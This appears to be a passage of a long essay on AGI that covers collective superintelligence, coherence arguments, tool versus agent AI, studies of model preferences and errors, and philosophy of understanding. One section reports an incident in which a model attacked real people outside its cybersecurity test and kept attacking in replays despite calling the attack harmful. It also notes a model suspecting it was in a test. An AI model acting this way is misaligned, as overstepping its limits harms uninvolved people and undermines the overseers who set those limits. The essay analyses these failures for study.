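The patchwork hypothesis allows for copies of one model, and Tomašev and colleagues expect such copies to have fewer conflicts with one another. But they mainly expect general intelligence to come from agents with complementary skills, and copies start with the same skills. Copies can differ only in what they have read, their tools and their instructions. The financial analysis results show that these differences can be enough to help.

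The hypothesis also concerns whether a network of weaker models reaches human level before any single model does. If a single model gets there first, AGI will not have begun as a patchwork, however useful teams of models later prove.

### Collective superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: making models larger, inventing new methods, using AI to improve AI, and combining many agents. Progress on one route can speed up the others. Combining many agents starts with agents that are each about as capable as a person, so it requires a smaller advance than building a general system from narrow ones.

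Such a collective could be an automated company with central direction, or a market in which agents respond to prices and auctions. Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why it might outdo human organisations. Its owners could train one specialist and run thousands of copies. Identical copies could pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their parameters, which people can't do with their brains. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so the company would need fewer layers of managers.

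The number of agents could also grow very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which includes the benefits of better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that lasted for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of an AI system for every one running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Even if the cost of the same AI work fell only fourfold a year, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

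Running more copies of a model doesn't make any one copy more intelligent. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having members who know and notice different things. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far copies of one model can get the second benefit. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem, and a computer can check the proofs. If the attempts are independent, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of 500 copies will succeed. But if the copies all fail because of the same blind spot, running 500 of them is no more likely to produce a proof than running one.

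Steps that have to happen in order are another obstacle. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, a superintelligent collective would have to do in about one year what tens of thousands of experts working in parallel could do in ten. If two of those ten years go to steps that each depend on the one before, adding more agents can't bring the total below two years. Running each agent faster could shorten the thinking, but not a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years.

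## Whether a superintelligence would act as one agent with one set of goals

The members of a superintelligent collective could disagree about what to do, as government departments do. Many people who write about AI safety think advanced AI will instead tend towards one set of goals, or a single consistent ranking of outcomes, because a system with inconsistent goals wastes resources working against itself.

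### The money pump

Suppose an agent owns watch C. It prefers watch B to C, so it pays a dealer $1 to swap. It prefers A to B, so it pays another dollar for A. But it also prefers C to A, so it pays a third dollar to get C back. It is now $3 poorer and owns the same watch as before. If its preferences stay the same, the dealer can do this a thousand times and make $3,000.

No ranking can contain such a loop. If the number U(x) measures how much the agent values x, the three preferences would require U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), but U(A) can't be greater than itself.

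Similar arguments apply to gambles. They are meant to show that an agent should value a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

U(gamble) = Σ p(o) · U(o).

A coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 0 is then worth 5, so the agent should prefer it to a guaranteed outcome worth 4. This is called maximising expected utility. As Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the usual claim is that any agent that departs from the theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would certainly do better in at least one situation.

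Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem proves this. An agent's ranking of its options might have gaps, for example. Suppose it has no preference between a job in Paris and one in Tokyo, even if the Paris job pays $1,000 less. The agent could swap Paris for Tokyo, then Tokyo for Paris at the lower salary, and end up $1,000 worse off. But it can avoid such losses and still keep the gap in its ranking by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up.

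A group's preferences can form a loop even if no member's do. Suppose three agents decide by majority vote. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. A dealer could use this loop to take money from the group, though he couldn't do the same to any member alone. The group could protect itself by giving every member the same ranking, but it could also just refuse to reopen past decisions.

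### Consistency without lasting goals

Whether the agent with the watches has lost anything depends on what it values. Perhaps it enjoys swapping. People pay for carousel rides that end where they began, and we don't usually think the carousel owner has exploited a flaw in their preferences.

Shah goes much further, arguing that whatever an agent does, one can write down a utility function that gives its actual history a value of 1 and every other history a value of 0. The agent's behaviour maximises this function perfectly. The same is true even of a program that prints random digits for ever. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that consistency by itself is compatible with any behaviour and so doesn't require an agent to pursue goals.

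AlphaGo, a less artificial example, plays to win but has no preferences about what happens after the game. An AI could likewise rank all the possible translations of a sentence, pick the best one, and have no goal beyond translating that sentence. Avoiding money pumps doesn't by itself give a system lasting goals about the world.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is still pressure in that direction. An agent that wants good watches and keeps losing money will probably drop one of the three preferences rather than come to value pointless swaps. It will then be better at getting the watches it wants. The argument seems right for an agent that already cares about the world and can change its own preferences, or whose developers change them, but it doesn't explain where the first preferences come from. The pressure may also be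 weak, because an agent with one loop among a million possible choices may never meet a dealer who finds it.

### From tools to agents

Competition between developers might give AI systems goals, even though consistency does not. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought an AI that only displayed its results could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, and he expected general AI to take this form.

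The essayist Gwern disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly for economic reasons. People want to reach their destination more than they want directions. Waiting for a human to approve each action also takes time, and by Amdahl's law that wait limits how fast a trading system can become, however good its software. When people played chess with computer help, they at first chose most of the moves themselves and later chose among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

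Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to collect and how long to think about each problem learns more from the same effort. Similarly, a medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. And since an agent can always choose to only answer questions, the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, though Gwern adds that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

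A tool's own advice could also lead its owner to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of an owner who asks a tool for the best plan that the owner's resources allow. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

The commercial prediction has held up well, since AI companies now sell agents and compete to make them more capable. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. But some of the actions Gwern lists are very modest. One is a transformer's attention, and selecting which words to draw on is very different from having plans for the world. Much of a language model's ability also comes from training to predict a fixed body of text, during which it doesn't choose its data or act on anything.

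Even if the best agent can match the best tool, people may still buy the tool. A hospital may prefer a slightly worse system if its doctors can check every recommendation before it affects a patient. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

Even if agents outcompete other AI systems, customers will want them for different things. Someone who wants a flight booked is happy with an agent that books it and stops, and Drexler's bounded services could include many such agents. So although competition is a good reason to expect many agents, it gives little reason to think they would all share one set of goals. Shared goals would require something more, such as a single owner or training that gave all the agents the same aims.

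### Whether preferences become more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences form a ranking. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then looked for the utilities that best fitted the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

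P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the AI chooses the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

This description fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a loop like the one with the watches. An AI that tossed a coin for every pair would produce loops 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are loops. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires.

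The models' utilities matched their freely chosen answers less closely. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the highest-utility option a little over 60 per cent of the time, more often than smaller models did.

Different models' rankings also became more alike with scale, but similar rankings wouldn't necessarily make the models work together. If two of them rank "You receive a pet parrot" highly, each favours getting the parrot itself.

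A model can choose between two sentences without having to act on its choice, and people often say they value things that they do little about. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a 2026 experiment that tested whether models' preferences affect their behaviour. The researchers first measured the preferences of seven models and found consistent rankings, much as Mazeika and colleagues had. Then they asked the models to enter writing competitions. A prompt might explain that if the essay won, a sponsor would pay for work expected to save 60 giant pandas. Other prompts offered something the model had ranked low.

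Three AI judges compared the results on four tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. None of the models did reliably better work on any task when the work was for an outcome it preferred. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives made no difference. But telling the models to try harder improved the writing on all four tasks, so they had not already been doing their best.

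The researchers conclude that the stated preferences are not desires that motivate behaviour. But the models' work could have been equally good across prizes for other reasons. A good surgeon, for example, operates just as carefully on a patient she dislikes. The models might also have suspected that the competitions were fake, although their written reasoning seldom suggested this, and they did worse work when the prize was something harmful, such as funding for bioweapons. The experiment does at least show that a model's stated preferences can be consistent without having much influence on what it does next.

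### Whether errors become more consistent

A model's mistakes are also evidence about its goals. If it keeps failing in the same way, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, whereas scattered failures suggest that it isn't pursuing any goal very steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving models the same task many times and dividing the error into two parts:

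error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. One that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 4. Both have the same total error. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

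The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder tasks take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the rise, because among attempts at the same question, the longer ones had more incoherent errors even though they were about as accurate. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of the models, so the increase seems to come when a model happens to reason for longer than usual.

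Size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance. The networks seemed to learn which point to move towards sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it.

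*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this technical measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence and doesn't justify conclusions about superintelligence. To illustrate the first objection, suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and its successor has 0.01 and 0.03. The successor makes a tenth as much error and its answers vary less, yet its error-incoherence has risen from 25 to 75 per cent. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0, the most coherent score possible.

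The measure does help with the narrower question of what a model's remaining failures will look like. Even there, the evidence is limited to tasks with clear right answers and models from 2025. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers reward the wrong behaviour, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve, because a better model will learn that behaviour more thoroughly.

A collective's errors could also be less scattered than its members' errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of one model's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. For example, with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 0.5 and the error-incoherence from 80 to 33 per cent. Ant colonies similarly choose nests more consistently than single ants do. But averaging does not change the bias, and it is little use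 for irreversible actions.

These findings are compatible with the growing consistency that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because larger models may give steadier answers about what they prefer while their mistakes on long, hard tasks remain erratic. Similarly, a person can have a settled order of preference among holidays and still make a different mistake each time she adds up a bill.

### When judgement and action come apart

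In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that some of them had acted against real people outside its cybersecurity tests. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this case caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case in a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work up to just before the attack, along with up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the target and what the test allowed.

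After about four additions, most of Mythos 5's responses described an attack as out of bounds and harmful to a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions in place. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, so it is hard to know what it would do if it didn't suspect one.

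Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they did not test this. Mythos 5 often decided during the task, for inadequate reasons, that its target was simulated. In many other runs it never considered the possibility of harm. In both cases, the judgement it gave when asked did not guide its work. This is a problem for attempts to discover a model's goals by asking it to choose between outcomes.

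A model without one set of goals could still be organised enough to do a lot of damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 original runs. If those runs score 1 and the others 0, variance makes up 79 per cent of the error, which looks like erratic failure. But in the replays that began just before the attack and had all 16 additions, every run ended the same way and variance contributed nothing. Whether Mythos 5 overstepped its limits differed from run to run, but its behaviour varied little once it was about to attack.

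## What understanding is, and whether performance can show it

When Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and then carried it out, it may have understood the harm and disregarded it, or it may only have produced words that fitted the question. To decide between these explanations, we need an account of what understanding is and what counts as evidence for it. We need the same account to assess Premise 2, that human-level work requires understanding what things mean.

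### Knowing why and understanding why

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a man whose house burned down because of faulty wiring. The man tells his young son the cause, so the boy knows why the house burned down. But the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

The boy has the right fact but can't connect it to anything. Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding requires grasping the explanatory links within a body of information, whereas a person can know facts one at a time. Stephen Grimm describes understanding as seeing how things depend on one another, so that one can work out how a change in one would affect the others. Someone who understood the fire would see that a circuit breaker might have prevented it and that new curtains probably wouldn't have.

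Alison Hills lists the abilities that mark understanding why something is so. Suppose a pipe burst because the water in it froze and expanded. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can infer that the pipe may have burst if she hears that the water froze, and she can work out the reason when told that the pipe burst on a frosty night. She can also make these kinds of inferences about similar cases, such as a full glass bottle in a freezer. People have these abilities to different extents, so understanding comes in degrees.

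An explanation can be coherent and still be false. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and their theory connected burning with rusting and breathing. There is no phlogiston, so most philosophers would deny that these chemists understood why wood burns. Kvanvig requires the central claims to be true but tolerates mistakes in peripheral ones. Catherine Elgin is more lenient. She points out that the ideal gas law helps physicists understand real gases, even though it treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, which is true of no real gas. On either view, a language model that invents a fluent, false account of a patient's illness doesn't understand the illness, but a few false beliefs wouldn't stop it from understanding medicine.

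Kvanvig and Grimm disagree about whether understanding depends on how it was acquired. Suppose a woman happens to pick up the one accurate history of the Comanche among many unreliable ones, and can then answer any question about their rise and fall. Kvanvig thinks she understands the history even if her luck means she doesn't know it. Grimm thinks this kind of luck rules out understanding too. If Kvanvig is right, the unusual way a language model is trained doesn't by itself count against its understanding.

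Understanding needs some of the shared information that Fodor's argument called for. Suppose one doctor knows that a patient takes a blood thinner and another knows that she has started taking aspirin. If they never share this, the hospital has both facts, but nobody there understands why she bruises so easily. The connections need only cover the subject in question, so a plumber can understand heating systems without relating them to opera. One can also test for the abilities on Hills's list without deciding whether they belong to a single subject, as the word "grasp" may suggest.

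### Words, situations and subjects

People also use "understand" for a word, a particular event or a whole subject, and someone can understand one without understanding another. A visitor to a football match may know roughly what "offside" means but not see why the referee has just stopped play, because she didn't notice where the defenders were standing. Someone who follows every decision in the match may not understand football well enough to predict how teams would play without the offside rule.

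Asking for a definition mainly tests whether someone understands a word, and asking who stood where tests whether they understand a situation. Testing whether they understand a subject takes explanations and predictions across many cases. Premise 2 is about what words and symbols mean, whereas Kvanvig, Grimm and Hills mostly discuss understanding events and subjects. So evidence that a language model understands tax law doesn't automatically settle whether the word "tax" means anything to it.

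### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave a reason to doubt that performance shows understanding, even if abilities are the mark of understanding. He imagined programmers writing out every typed conversation, up to some fixed length, in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, and storing them all in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. The machine could discuss grief or chess convincingly, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster because all it does is search a list.

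Nobody could build this machine. With 30 characters to choose from, the number of possible conversations of 1,000 characters, or about half a page, is

30^1,000 ≈ 10^1,477.

The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Even without the gibberish, there would be too many conversations to store. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. At that rate, there would be about 2^1,000, or 10^301, plausible conversations of 1,000 letters. A language model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each has room for about two billion of them as plain text.

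A language model must therefore construct most of its replies from something far smaller than a list of them. To do this well on many subjects, it has to use regularities in language and in the things people write about. Some of those regularities may be shallow, so this doesn't show that the model understands, but it does show that no real system works like Block's machine.

The case still proves that good replies in a conversation of limited length don't logically guarantee intelligence, so intelligence can't be correctly defined by the replies alone. But the replies may be excellent evidence of intelligence. A student could answer 100 yes-or-no questions correctly by tossing a coin, but the chance is about 1 in 10^30, so teachers are right to ignore that possibility.

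### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues concluded from the performance of current language models that these models already have general intelligence, which they define informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment at the university's San Diego campus, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second is expert work, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues think the best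 models had reached the first two levels and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

Their case depends on applying one standard to people and machines. People judge each other's understanding by conversation, behaviour and success with problems, without looking inside each other's heads. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues argue that AI should be judged the same way. Some critics object that language models lack a model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed, which is close to what Grimm means by seeing how things hang together.

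They also dismiss the complaint that language models need far more examples than children do. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. The two do play equally well now, but human-level work includes learning new jobs, and a worker who needs ten times as long to learn them is at a disadvantage.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in a comment on the Daily Nous post that a large enough lookup table would also meet their definition. In his view, people who judge a stranger to be intelligent also rely on knowing that the stranger has a human brain and isn't cheating with a phone. A shopper can reasonably identify fruit at a glance, but not once she knows that the shop may stock convincing imitations.

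Maudlin is right that background knowledge about a system affects what its performance shows. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Background knowledge can also count in a model's favour. For instance, knowing that its storage is limited lets us rule out that it answers from a lookup table.

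### Similar answers from different processes

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on a short reply they published in *Nature*. They argue that very different processes can produce similar outputs, and that only some of those processes support judgement and reliable generalisation. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell whether photographs contained people, even in photographs they had never seen. This ability doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

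Their more recent example is a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

These examples give us good reason to distrust narrow tests. They don't support the stronger claim, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make, that similar behaviour provides no insight into whether the right processes lie behind it. Giving a confident verdict on thin evidence is behaviour too, and the researchers discovered the difference by recording more behaviour than the final ratings. Suppose two people walk to the station every morning, one using a map of the town in her head and the other following a memorised series of turns. They look the same until someone closes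 a street. A difference between two workers that no change in circumstances could expose might matter to whether they have minds, but it couldn't make one of them worse at the job.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that current language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long-horizon reasoning, rely heavily on people to set up and correct their work, and remain brittle outside prepared tests. The claim about goals fits the experiment in which models' stated preferences had no reliable effect on their writing. But the claim about long-horizon reasoning is hard to reconcile with an AI that translated a 500,000-line program in under two weeks, and the 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best models can handle at least some kinds of novelty.

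Their economic evidence is indirect. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. These figures depend not only on what AI can do but also on its price, how fast firms reorganise and how far managers trust it, so even a very capable AI could produce small gains.

They accept that AI had solved some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but attribute this mainly to rapid search and recombination of existing techniques. They add that some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. Obscurity can't explain the later results. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that in July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem that had been open since 1939.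 Four months later, AI helped to settle the most famous problem in mathematics.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. A formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. For a million, it gives about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error always stays within a certain limit,

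|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ C · √x · ln x,

where π(x) is the true number of primes up to x, C is some fixed number and x is at least 2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two comparison tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one, and several independently written checking programs had accepted the proof.

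Mowshowitz's post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's own account of the work at length. Alpöge says he had Claude combine two very different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided it to the right counterpart of that setting in the full problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

He gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof builds on an argument that Stepanov used on a related problem. That argument relies on how many times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate the argument by chaining together operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √X of them for a sum with X terms. Alpöge expects this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

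Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means general intelligence has arrived. If it had, he argues, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* agrees that this proof seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, but adds that other recent AI results did not require such guidance. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Quanta's reporter contrasted Alpöge's months of work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. So this proof seems to have depended heavily on people, but that is no longer true of AI mathematics in general.

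Marcus makes a better point about checking. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics built over years. Medicine and business have nothing similar, and a doctor may wait months to find out whether a decision was right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, also emphasises checking but draws a more alarming conclusion. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Neither argument is a reason to think that the proof should make Claude much better at negotiating a contract.

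It is harder to tell what the proof shows about understanding. Claude can't have looked it up, because nobody had written it before. Lean's checking couldn't have produced it alone either. Lean rejects invalid steps, but countless valid steps lead nowhere, so something had to choose a direction. Applying an explanation to similar cases is one of the abilities on Hills's list, and Alpöge reports that the method extends easily to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a much larger family of functions. But he and Claude worked together, so it isn't clear how much of that ability is Claude's.

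Another ability on the list is explaining something in one's own words, and so far there is little sign of an explanation that other mathematicians can follow. Alpöge published no full written version of the proof. He first said it would run to more than 250,000 pages, a figure that Marcus repeats as a criticism. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this number a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. One expert told Quanta that Alpöge's outline of the argument reads as if "an insane person" had written it.

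For now, mathematicians are in the same position as the boy whose house burned down, because they have learned a fact from an excellent source but can't yet see how it fits with the rest of what they know. The checking programs have gone through every step, but they can't explain the argument or adapt it to a new problem. A system can therefore establish that a theorem is true without understanding why, so we have to look for Claude's understanding in how it found the proof and what else it can do with the ideas.

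### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Even a clear explanation can be misleading evidence of understanding. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then failed to produce rhymes in that pattern but, when asked, correctly answered that its words didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

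They begin with the reason exams work for people. Let f*(x) be 1 if x is a correct use of a concept and 0 if it isn't, and let f(x) be somebody's own verdict. There are endless ways in which f could differ from f*, but people make only a few kinds of mistake. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. Examiners can therefore choose a small set of questions, S, that catches every usual misunderstanding. For people,

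if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A machine that misunderstands things in ways people don't could get all of S right and still not have the concept. High marks in an exam designed for people would then be much weaker evidence of understanding in the machine than in a student.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked the models to judge whether examples fitted a concept, to produce examples under certain constraints, and to edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. After giving a correct definition, the models failed on 40 per cent of the production tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They got a little over a quarter of the judging questions wrong, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55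 on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

Another experiment tested whether models contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did so only about 2 per cent of the time, but it still failed on 52 per cent of the editing tasks in the main experiment, so a model can apply a mistaken idea quite consistently.

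In a third test, models wrote new questions on topics where they had just answered correctly, then answered them and graded the answers. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues double this figure to adjust for guessing, and present the result, 0.62, as a lower bound on the rate of Potemkin understanding. They reason that every mismatch exposes a mistake in either the answer or the grade. That supports the 31 per cent figure but not the doubled one. Even within the 31 per cent, some mistakes may be slips that people also make with concepts they understand.

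The researchers also did not give the tasks to a group of people. They argue from examples that anyone who understood the concepts would avoid such errors, and the failed rhymes are a convincing case. Other examples are less clear, because people can know an idea and still misapply it. The students who learned to plan a garden with the least common multiple often couldn't use it to arrange a band. Experts might disagree about some of the material, which included posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

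All seven models in the main experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates don't describe the best models of late 2026. The problem with definitions doesn't depend on those rates, though. Teachers can take a good definition as a sign that a student will handle most ordinary examples, because in people the two usually go together. Someone testing a machine has to test the examples too. Mancoridis and colleagues found that even a correct definition plus a few correct answers about examples made only a modest difference to how well a model did on the next ten.

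## How words and symbols could be about things in the world

A model that defines and applies the word "haiku" correctly can use the word. Philosophers also ask what makes the word about a kind of poem, and not just a string of letters that the model handles well. A map is about a town because somebody drew it to match the town, but a crack in a wall that happens to have the same shape as the map isn't about anything. People who accept premise 3, that understanding requires grounding, often think a language model's words are more like the crack than the map.

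### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a locked room with a book of rules in English. People outside push in sheets of Chinese characters, which he can't read. He looks up their shapes in the book, copies out the characters it lists in response, and pushes those back out. He doesn't know that the sheets coming in are questions and that the ones going out are answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand Chinese.

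He later set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs work on symbols purely by their form.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Form alone is not enough to produce content.

Therefore, running a program is not enough to produce a mind. The story of the room supports the third step, because Searle has every rule about the form of Chinese and still does not know what the conversation is about.

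According to what Searle called the systems reply, the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if something inside a person understands Chinese, the person must know about it. But a man who had memorised the rules could give his opinion in Chinese about a novel and be unable to say in English what he had discussed. He would be a little like the split-brain patient who picked out a key with her left hand and denied having seen the word. Such a man might contain an understanding of Chinese that his English-speaking side can't access.

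The rule book also makes the work look much smaller than it is. A language model that uses a trillion parameters per token needs about two trillion multiplications and additions to produce each token. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 60,000 years to work out the first token of his reply. This is a reason to distrust our intuitions about the room, though it doesn't prove that anything in it understands.

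The robot reply is that the room lacks contact with the things its symbols are about. If the computer controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for a hamburger could be connected to actual hamburgers. Searle replied that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. He would follow rules for those too, without knowing that they came from a camera or that the symbols he sent out were moving an arm. He added that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

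The two objections are stronger together. If the question is whether the whole robot understands, it doesn't matter that the man inside can't tell where his symbols come from, since no single neuron in a person's brain can identify the source of its signals either. Searle thought that a machine would also need the causal powers of a brain.

Searle's argument is hard to use against human-level AI because he stipulates that the room's answers are perfect. If he is right, a system could do some human-level work without any understanding, which contradicts premise 2, that such work requires understanding. A critic of AI would also have to explain why a real room would eventually give bad answers.

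### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated the problem in 1990. Suppose you want to learn Chinese and have only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. It defines each string of characters with other strings, which are defined with still others. Harnad thought you might manage this if you already knew another language, since codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts with the help of languages they knew. But if you had no first language, you would go endlessly from one meaningless symbol to the next. The symbol grounding problem, as he called it, is how symbols can have meaning for a system itself, and not only for the people who interpret it.

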